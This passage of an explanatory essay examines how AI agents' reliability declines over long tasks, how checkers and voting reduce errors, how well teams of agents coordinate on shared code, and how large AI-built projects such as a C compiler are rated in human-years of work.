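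Early design choices cause a different problem, because their drawbacks appear late. A team that divides a program into modules by following its flowchart can finish every module on time and pass every test, then find that every module has to change when someone wants to store the data differently. An agent that is excellent at 80-hour tasks could therefore complete all 250 pieces of a ten-human-year project and still produce a program that is impractical to change. Tests of week-long tasks would not reveal this weakness, because the tasks end before the problems appear.

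An AI might be able to correct such choices faster than people can. Companies keep bad designs for years because rewriting a large program takes many human-years. If agents could rewrite it in a few days, an early mistake would matter much less. Fast rewriting would not help with choices that other people rely on, such as a file format that thousands of customers use.

### Shannon's theory and Amundsen's voyage

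Even a task that does take years isn't necessarily hard in proportion to its length. Adam Scholl, in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, and that Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage through the Canadian Arctic. Scholl asks whether it makes sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. He doubts that a single unit of time can describe every kind of difficulty, since digging a canal across Mexico by hand is hard in a different way from discovering the laws of electromagnetism.

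The comparison also depends on whether one counts calendar years or human-years. Amundsen sailed with six companions, so the voyage took about 21 human-years, roughly four times as many as Shannon's theory. Much of that time was spent waiting, because the ship was in the ice for three winters.

Some commenters on Scholl's post replied that the time horizon doesn't need a theory behind it, because it is an observed trend that has held up well, like the steady improvement of language models as they get larger. This is a reasonable defence of predictions within the range of METR's data, but it doesn't help much with tasks of several years, because nobody has observed the trend at that length.

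A better reply, from another commenter, is that time is a stand-in for search and learning. Someone who works on a hard problem for longer can try more approaches, get more feedback and understand the problem better. Longer tasks also offer far more possible sequences of steps, most of them useless, and much of the skill lies in avoiding the useless ones. On this view, digging a canal is a bad counterexample because it repeats the same few movements. METR's rule would exclude it anyway, since a thousand people could each dig a stretch.

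This reply explains why longer tasks tend to be harder, but not why two tasks of equal length should be equally hard. The commenter accepts that someone with much better first guesses would need far less search. For a discovery like Shannon's, it isn't clear whose time to count. METR times people who already have the skills for a task, and before Shannon nobody had the skills for information theory. Someone who knows the theory today could write out its main results in a few days. Shannon's five years measure how long the discovery took one unusual person. Someone else might have taken two years or twenty, or never have found it.

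## How errors add up over long work, and what checking changes

Even a project that divides neatly into fifty week-long parts can fail because one part is wrong and nobody notices. An agent with a 50% chance of getting each part right would almost never get all fifty right on the first attempt. Its chance of finishing the project depends on how its errors accumulate and how reliably a person or program catches them.

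### The half-life model

The simplest account of how errors accumulate comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. The agent's success rate then falls with the length of the task in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

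$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

*S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *T*₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. So an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

A task would produce this curve if it consisted of many small steps, each with its own chance of failure, and the agent could not recover from a failed step. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it.

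Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged by eye, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, while using one adjustable number instead of two. However, the measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, about 25% of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, or 18% of its 50% horizon, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*.

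In the model, halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon, which explains why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at the same pace for years. But a commenter on the forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* points out that the two no longer grow at the same pace.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which adds a second number, *k*:

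$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

With a *k* of 1 this is the half-life model. With a lower *k*, success falls more slowly beyond the 50% horizon. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. METR's own curve fitted slightly better still. All three curves are similar near the 50% horizon but differ greatly far from it, as they do here for an agent with a 40-hour horizon:

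| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Chance of finishing an undivided 2,000-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 35 minutes | 13 hours | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 2 minutes | 6 hours | 0.07% |
| METR's curve, *β* = 1 | 24 minutes | 10 hours | 2% |

The half-life figure is 2⁻⁵⁰, because the project is fifty half-lives long. The other two figures are far higher, but on any of these curves the agent will almost certainly fail if it has to do the whole project in one go.

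### Fifty parts and a checker

Suppose someone divides the 2,000-hour project into fifty 40-hour parts, and the agent has a 50% chance of getting a part right on each try. A checker, which could be a set of tests, a person or another AI, examines each result, and the agent restarts the part until the checker accepts it. The checker accepts all correct work but also some incorrect work.

If the checker passes 10% of bad parts, then out of 200 tries it accepts 100 good parts and 10 bad ones. About 91% of accepted parts are therefore good, and the chance that all fifty are good is 0.909⁵⁰, or 0.9%. In general, if the agent succeeds with probability *p* and the checker passes a fraction *f* of bad work, the chance that all *n* parts are good is:

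$$P(\text{all good}) = \left(\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}\right)^{n}$$

| Bad parts that the checker passes | Accepted parts that are good | Chance that all fifty are good | Average number of bad parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no checking) | 50% | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion | 25 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.9% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 99.0% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |

With a perfect checker, the agent needs about 100 tries to complete the fifty parts, so retrying only doubles the work.

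Improving the checker can help as much as greatly improving the agent. Cutting the share of bad parts that the checker misses from 10% to 1% helps as much as raising the agent's success rate from 50% to 91%. On METR's curve with a *β* of 1, that rise in success rate would require a time horizon ten times as long, or about a year of progress at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

A checker that is too strict also does harm. If the checker that passes 1% of bad parts also rejected half of the good ones, the chance that all fifty parts are good would fall from 61% to 37%. The agent would need more tries, and each additional bad part would be another chance for the checker to pass an error.

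Dividing the work without checking the parts could lower the chance of success. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on economics of a s i agents*, argues that if the hazard rate declines during a task, each fresh agent starts again at the high initial rate, so a single agent that keeps retrying does better than several that split the work. The Weibull curve supports part of this, since fifty unchecked parts have a far lower chance of success than the undivided project's 0.07%. But at 0.07%, a single agent would need about 1,400 attempts at the whole project on average. With a good checker for the parts, about 100 attempts at pieces one-fiftieth of the size would be enough.

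### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that a failed part has the same chance of success on the next try. This is not true in METR's data, where GPT-5 failed some tasks near its horizon every time. If even one of the fifty parts is beyond the agent, a perfect checker will reject every attempt at it and the project will stall. A checker that passes 1% of bad work will accept a bad version after about 100 tries, and the finished project will contain an error. A sensible manager would stop long before that and give the part to someone else.

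Two checkers that each pass 10% of bad parts would together pass only 1% if their mistakes were independent. But if both are copies of the model that did the work, they may miss many of the same errors, in which case the second adds little.

The parts also have to fit together. Fifty parts form 1,225 pairs. If each pair has a one in a thousand chance of clashing, the chance that no pair clashes is only 29%, even if every part passes its own tests.

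The instructions for a part can be wrong as well. If each of the fifty specifications has a 1% chance of asking for the wrong thing, the chance that all fifty are right is only 61%. A checker that compares the work with its specification will not find these mistakes.

In another way, the example is too strict, because most large programs contain errors and are still useful. A project with four or five bad parts may need only some repairs, if a test of the whole system shows which parts are bad.

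Automatic checkers catch only some kinds of error. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tested a program that checks a model's reasoning as the model writes it and inserts corrections. This raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% on one model, and by 1.4 and 3 percentage points on two others. The program could evaluate only steps written in a form it could extract and verify, so it missed mistakes in ordinary prose.

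### Why agents fail more often at longer tasks

Retrying helps if the agent failed by bad luck, but not if the task contains something it cannot do. Oliver Sourbut, an AI researcher, favours an explanation closer to the second. He treats the time a human needs for a task as a rough count of its demanding subtasks, and the hazard rate as the share of such subtasks that the agent has not learned to do. A longer task is more likely to contain one the agent can't do, so an agent that can do 98% of them has about an even chance of completing a task with 34. Under this explanation, the time the agent has already spent working does not affect its chance of failing at the next subtask.

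This would explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same task end the same way more often than its length and the model's ability alone predict. Since some sets of runs had mixed results, success on some subtasks must also depend on chance. Sourbut suspects that the share of unlearned subtasks shrinks mainly as developers train models on more relevant examples. If so, longer horizons in software may not carry over to fields with little training data.

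Cozmin Ududec starts from a more general description. Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a recorded talk, splits a task into *n* necessary steps and writes *π*ᵢ for the chance of doing step *i* well enough, given that the earlier steps went well enough:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{1}{\pi_i}\Big)$$

The more likely a step is to fail, the more it adds to the sum. A step with a 50% chance of success adds as much as 69 steps with a 99% chance. In the half-life model, the sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, but Ududec also lets it grow faster or slower.

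Certain groups of models do better or worse on the same tasks than METR's formula predicts. Ududec's version removed that pattern, but a similar one among the tasks remained, and Ududec did not know why. The statistical model also does not specify what counts as a step in an agent's actual work.

Agents may fail more often on longer tasks even if errors don't accumulate. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. In this kind of model, an agent with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*), which is METR's formula with a *β* of 1. The post argues that this model explains the data about as well as the half-life model does, so a good fit to either one does not show why agents fail.

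Another possibility is that people do better at long tasks because they recover better from mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. For tasks eight times as long, at 12 hours, the half-life model implies a success rate of 0.4%, but the actual rate was above 20%. AI agents have also become better at recovering. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often than a version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had failed.

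However, a success rate that falls more slowly as tasks get longer can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half nine hours, with a constant hazard rate within each task. The average success rate falls by 29% as task length increases from zero to one hour, but only by about 8% from nine to ten hours, because the agent already fails nearly all of the hard tasks at nine hours. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any METR curve with a *β* of 1 or less could arise in this way. METR's curves therefore can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as they work.

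Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied recovery more directly in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, using an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the mistake before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Because the sample included only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

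*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents are over long work.

### Whether errors lead to more errors

Researchers can study accumulating errors more directly with artificial tasks in which they can check every step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. This required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but when answering without reasoning first, even the best model tested had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

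Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes a model made at turn 100. Larger models showed the same effect, but versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering did not.

Reasoning also allowed much longer runs. When the models had to add up many words in a single turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

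A later paper, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), however, found that reasoning models were also more likely to make a mistake after making earlier ones. The effect varied by task and was weaker when models wrote code.

A longer task can also make its early steps harder. Zhao gave a small reasoning model 100 chains of simple arithmetic, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got all of those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one, mostly because the longer prompt contained longer lists of numbers. When the model started a new task at step 25 with the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. This favours dividing work into parts, provided someone has checked the value passed from one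 part to the next.

The half-life model describes many controlled tests fairly well. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers 10,664 runs, a constant failure rate per step gave the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped sharply once tasks reached a certain length, and strong models were nearly perfect below that length.

The rate of decline depends heavily on the kind of work. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models and found that their average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. Scores for software engineering halved, while those for extracting information from documents hardly changed. Fifty weeks of document processing could therefore be much easier for an agent than fifty weeks of programming.

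### A million moves without an error

The longest error-free run in these experiments was on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports completing the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering.

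They used a separate call to the model for each move and supplied the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of *k* with probability:

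$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

At an error rate of one in a thousand, a model without voting would make about 1,000 mistakes in the whole puzzle. With a lead of three votes, it would average one mistake per billion moves and have a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle without any.

This calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that some moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. They discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of confusion. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

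*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used a similar method on a less repetitive calculation. A model computed an MD5 checksum, a short code derived from a piece of data, through a chain of 196 dependent steps. Repeating the basic operations and comparing the answers made the arithmetic reliable.

A person making one move every five seconds would need about 1,460 hours, or almost nine working months, to solve the Hanoi puzzle. Solving it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini can do nine months of a programmer's work, because the strategy fits in a short prompt and a program of a few lines can print the whole solution.

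These experiments show that very long work can succeed despite a small error rate per step, if the plan is correct and each step has an answer that repeated attempts can agree on. Most parts of a project have no such answer. Two programmers can build good checkout pages with different code, and the system would count these as two different answers. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each piece, because longer answers rarely match exactly. They suggest that an AI could judge whether different answers are equivalent, but the result would then depend on how often that judge is wrong.

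The puzzles also leave out deciding what the steps should be. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. But the Hanoi test is stricter than programming in one respect, because a single wrong move counts as failure, while a programmer who finds a mistake in week 30 can usually go back and fix it.

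## How well AI agents work in teams

Multiple agents can share a job of several human-years. If someone has divided it into fifty week-long parts, fifty copies of the same agent could work on them at once. People lose effort when they divide work like this. By the open-source estimates, ten people produce only 4.6 to 6.3 times as much as one. Results for agents vary more. In controlled tests, teams of agents solved almost twice as many tasks as a single agent in one field, but less than a third as many in another.

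### How agent teams are organised

In most agent teams, one agent manages the others. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The agent that receives the job can start other agents, called subagents, by sending each one a message about its part. Each subagent has its own conversation, works on the same files as the others, and reports back when it finishes.

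*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a stricter version. The manager first gets the program running, using empty stand-ins for missing functions where necessary, and gives each agent a separate copy of the code. It then merges the finished parts into the main copy. If a part conflicts with the main copy, the agent that wrote that part has to fix the conflict.

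Agents can also work as a team without a manager. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), up to 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, worked on one program this way. Each agent claims part of the work on a shared board, writes and tests that part in its own copy of the code, merges it into the main version, and posts a summary of at most 300 characters. Agents also post confirmed facts and failed ideas. Their instructions describe the failed ideas as the most valuable entries, because they keep other agents from trying the same thing.

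Agents can also try the same task independently and submit competing answers. This needs almost no coordination, but someone has to pick out a correct answer. That is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and much harder for a large program with hidden bugs.

### The Google and MIT study

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One kind of team had a manager, one was made up of equals who discussed their answers, and one combined the two. In the fourth, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total computing budget, so a team could not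 outperform the single agent just by doing more work.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Work in a command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another the company's filings, and a third can look at its operations, while the manager combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short chain of steps: look up the recipe, put the ingredients in place, and craft. Teams with a manager assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Messages about these assignments used up budget that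 a single agent would have spent on the task.

A single agent needed about 7 rounds of reasoning per task on average, while a team with a manager needed about 28. Across arrangements of up to four agents, the number of rounds grew with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, which is close to how the number of pairs grows in a human team.

The study's most robust finding is that teams stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Single agents complete far fewer than 45% of projects that take several human-years, so this finding doesn't rule out gains from teams on those projects. But teams don't always help when a single agent scores low, as the command-line tasks show. The tasks were also very short, with an average attempt using only about 4,800 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word), far fewer than a week of work would take.

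Other comparisons with equal computing budgets also favour the single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (2026) tested Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models on questions that require several facts. One agent did at least as well as each of five kinds of team, unless the researchers made it harder for the agent to use its source text. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with separate roles only tied with one agent, even when the team had two to three times the computing budget.

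### Two agents on the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to the same program, working in its own copy and messaging its partner. The researchers then merged the two copies and tested both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that had to add both features.

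On the 46 tasks also tried with larger teams, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop would happen even without coordination problems if each additional agent adds a feature that also has to work. But if every agent succeeded independently at the rate implied by the pairs, teams of three would succeed 57% of the time and teams of four 47%, well above the actual results.

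The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, close to the 16% of the day that developers spent in unplanned conversation in the study Herbsleb and Mockus cite. The messages reduced clashes over who edits which lines but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. When Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs, the most common cause, at 42%, was that an agent had been told its partner's plan but did not take it into account.

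A newer study separates the effect of dividing the work from the effect of not knowing what the other agent has to do. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, wrote pairs of requests for the same program. In "contradictory" pairs, the obvious solutions clash, but a single design can satisfy both requests. In "complementary" pairs, the two solutions have to connect, for example because one supplies data that the other uses. The table gives the success rates of Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs:

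| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% |
| A manager knows both requests and delegates them | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents work at once, know both requests and can send messages | 56% | 83% |
| One agent finishes, then the other starts from its code | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work at once, know only their own request and can send messages | 20% | 63% |
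| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Dividing the work did little harm if the agents knew both requests. Letting them send messages was a poor substitute for this knowledge, partly because they used messages badly. The agents left about a third of the messages unread and read only 21–23% before they started editing. Some pairs agreed on a correct design but failed because one agent had changed something trivial, such as the style of quotation marks, so the two versions no longer merged.

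The stronger model still had the problem, and three open-weight models (Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM) had similar losses. However, Mediratta and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that require coordination, so their figures don't show how much an ordinary project would suffer. A sensible manager would also tell two people about each other's work if their requests conflicted. Neither study had pairs of people do the same tasks, so nobody knows whether people would have done better under the same conditions.

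Simple coordination rules may help agents work together. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents that edited code at the same time without coordinating did worse than a single agent. Having them claim files, announce their progress and check what the others were doing improved the results. An AI model judged most of the results, so the evidence is weaker than in the other two studies.

### Teams that build whole programs

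These tasks are all small enough for one agent. Lyu and colleagues used a larger kind, from a benchmark called ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild an existing program from its documentation. They can run the original but cannot read its code, and hidden tests measure how much of its behaviour they have reproduced. The researchers let the main agent use up to 20 subagents at once and compared the results with those of one agent working alone:

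| Model | One agent, random tasks | Team, random tasks | Cost of the team | Team's gain on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times | 8.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times | 6.0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times | 2.8 points |

The scores are the average share of hidden tests passed. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain on the random tasks came from a single program. The teams didn't save much time either. Compared with one agent using the same model, they took about as long with GPT-5.6 Sol, a third longer with GPT-6 Sol, and 14% less time with GPT-6.1 Sol.

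Much of the gain on hard tasks may have come from extra checking rather than the division of labour. A lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent tended to stop as soon as its own tests passed. When the researchers told it to explore the original program thoroughly before starting, its average score rose by 6.7 points, most of the 8.8-point gain from using a team. The median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the team, so the instruction helped a lot on a few tasks and little on the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol kept working longer without being told to, so a team had less room to improve on its results.

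Claude Opus 5.5 gave a similar result on ten of the programs. Its teams scored 95.5% and cost 3.1 times as much as a single agent, which scored 90.7%.

Dividing a program among agents can also leave gaps between the parts. When a GPT-5.6 Sol team rebuilt the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine libraries to a subagent. A single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed. No agent on the team had written the code connecting the core to two of the libraries, and 69 of those tests depended on it.

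Zhan and colleagues tested much larger teams on the five hardest ProgramBench tasks. Every team had six hours, so larger teams also used far more computing. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, 8 agents passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5%, and 128 passed 28.8%. On one task, the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

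A team of 128 agents passed about 1.5 times as many tests as one agent. The open-source estimates imply that 128 people produce 25 to 48 times as much as one person. The two figures are not directly comparable, because agents pass the easiest tests first and each further test may take much more work. But they show that multiplying one agent's output by a factor taken from human teams would be misleading.

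Large teams did save time. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, 32 agents within an hour, and 8 agents within an hour and a half. The single agent had not reached 30% after two hours. For a company with a deadline, the time saved may be worth the cost.

Agents probably use the fewest tokens each when they work in small teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the number of tokens each agent read and wrote was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. This doesn't measure whether the agents' programs worked.

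### Where agents differ from people

A person who joins a large software project may need months to become useful. A new agent can read the project's notes in minutes, and a manager can start or replace one at any time.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests that agents may soon be unusually good, perhaps better than people, at work divided into many small pieces. They could leave good notes for other copies of themselves and quickly work out the state of a project from limited information. Greenblatt thinks AI is already far better than people at taking in a complicated situation if it is written down clearly. If this is right, Ought's relay, in which people spent whole turns reading their predecessors' notes, is a poor guide to how well agents would do.

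Some evidence supports this view. Lyu and colleagues took programs that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and continued the work in two ways. In one, the agent kept its old conversation. In the other, it started again every three hours with an empty conversation and only the files to go on. A person who forgot the whole project that often would get very little done, but the agent with fresh starts made faster progress over the first hour in all six comparisons. The two approaches usually ended up close together. In one case, the agent with the old conversation spent an hour checking the one open item in its notes and had gained nothing six hours later.

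But good records don't help if agents misread them. When Mediratta and colleagues let a second agent see the history of the first agent's edits, it overwrote the first agent's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% without the history. The second agent often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at its own task. When it couldn't see the history, it sometimes accepted the same code as part of the program and built on it.

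Copies of one model have the same training, so they may miss many of the same errors, whereas ten people reviewing a design bring experience from different careers. Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed different models. Mixed teams with a manager scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model, and mixed teams of equals scored 2 points higher. Mixing also brought in weaker models, so these results don't settle whether variety helps.

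For these reasons, human teams may not be the best comparison. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares agent teams with networks of computers, which also have to keep their data consistent, wait for slow machines and handle failures. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025), by contrast, argues that research on how companies grow can help explain what happens as agent systems grow.

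### Whether the discount from human teams applies

A rating in human-years measures how much work people would have needed, so it doesn't depend on how many agents did the job. If agents build the invoicing system described earlier, its solo time and the human team's effort are the same whether the company uses four agents or four hundred. The discount for coordination applies when converting between those two human figures. Coordination among the agents adds to the computing bill.

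A discount also helps predict what many copies of an agent could do together, but the discount from human teams is the wrong one. In the random ProgramBench tasks, the main agent typically started 7 to 10 subagents. The open-source estimates imply that ten people need 1.6 to 2.2 times the effort of one person to make the same product. The agent teams cost 2.6 to 3.2 times as much as one agent, although part of that paid for extra checking and a slightly better program. On financial analysis, a team got better results than one agent on the same budget, so there was no discount.

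Evidence from human teams is a better guide to which jobs will divide well among agents than to how much teamwork will help or hurt. Like people, agents gain from separable work and lose when they split a chain of steps or don't know what their colleagues are doing. Measuring how much they gain or lose requires testing the particular model on the particular kind of work, and the results soon go out of date. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will train teamwork into their models instead of relying on clever instructions, which could reduce the losses considerably. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says the company is still very uncertain about how agents will interact at scale.

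## What AI has completed among jobs rated at months or years

In February 2026, Anthropic published a C compiler that sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written in two weeks. It is the best documented of several AI projects that people have rated at months or years of human work. The ratings are all estimates, because nobody paid a person to do the same work alone. Most of the results had serious defects.

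### Anthropic's C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes his simple setup. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code and claimed a task by writing a small text file, so that other agents would choose something else. When an agent finished, a script started a new one with an empty memory. There was no manager, and each agent usually picked the next most obvious problem.

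The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. It can build a working Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini wrote none of the compiler but did a lot of work to support it, including finding good test suites, writing programs to check the results, and designing new tests whenever the agents made a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added a stricter system for testing each change.

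Building the kernel required a cleverer human intervention. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But building the kernel was a single job, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini divided the job by having GCC, an established compiler, compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files, leaving only the rest to the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in those remaining files. Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files. This method depended on already having a working C compiler.

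The compiler could not fully replace GCC. It still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the code it produced for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program, were unfinished and had bugs. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisations were turned off. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these problems, without much success.

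Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, was still generally impressed by the code, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*.

Carlini did not estimate how long a person would have needed, but wrote that the $20,000 was a fraction of what it would have cost to do the work alone. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for METR's engineers, $20,000 pays for 200 hours, or five working weeks, so the job should take a person much longer than that. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who expects agents to be good at highly divided work, lists the compiler among tasks that would take people months to years.

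### What a line count is worth

COCOMO, a cost model that predicts effort from lines of code, gives a much higher figure. Its three basic equations, one for each type of project, give 25, 43 or 75 human-years for a 100,000-line product. At $100 an hour, that labour would cost $5 million to $15 million, or 250 to 750 times as much as the agents. If one good engineer could write an equally flawed compiler in a year, the labour would cost ten times as much as the agents.

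One problem is that the line count comes from the AI, while COCOMO's equations describe human teams, who have some reason not to write more code than they need. Carlini found that agents often wrote new code for something the program could already do, and assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. If this agent had removed another 20,000 lines without changing what the compiler does, the compiler would be better, but COCOMO's lowest estimate would fall from 25 human-years to 20.

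The model also assumes that the product works. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced that hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had built a web browser in about a week. The browser had over a million lines of code, which the basic equations convert to 280 to 1,200 human-years. Outside programmers soon found that many versions of the code did not compile, and that the browser used parts of Servo, an existing browser engine. The line count includes code that was broken when the agents wrote it and might need replacing.

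A METR researcher informally estimated that projects like the browser and the compiler would take many weeks or months of human work. That is also a guess, but at least it is about how long people would need to produce something similar, not how long they would need to write the same number of lines.

### Rebuilding programs that already exist

Epoch AI and METR built the MirrorCode benchmark around a kind of large job that is easier to score. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, as in the ProgramBench tasks that agent teams attempted.

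In results from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI and METR guessed that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The simplest COCOMO equation gives 44 person-months for a program of that size, at least ten times as long as even the high end of that guess.

Part of that difference may be because rebuilding a program is easier than inventing it. Gotree's creators had to decide which commands biologists needed and how each should behave, while someone copying it can settle any question by running the original. A rating for the copy should therefore exclude much of the work that went into the first version, even if the two programs end up the same.

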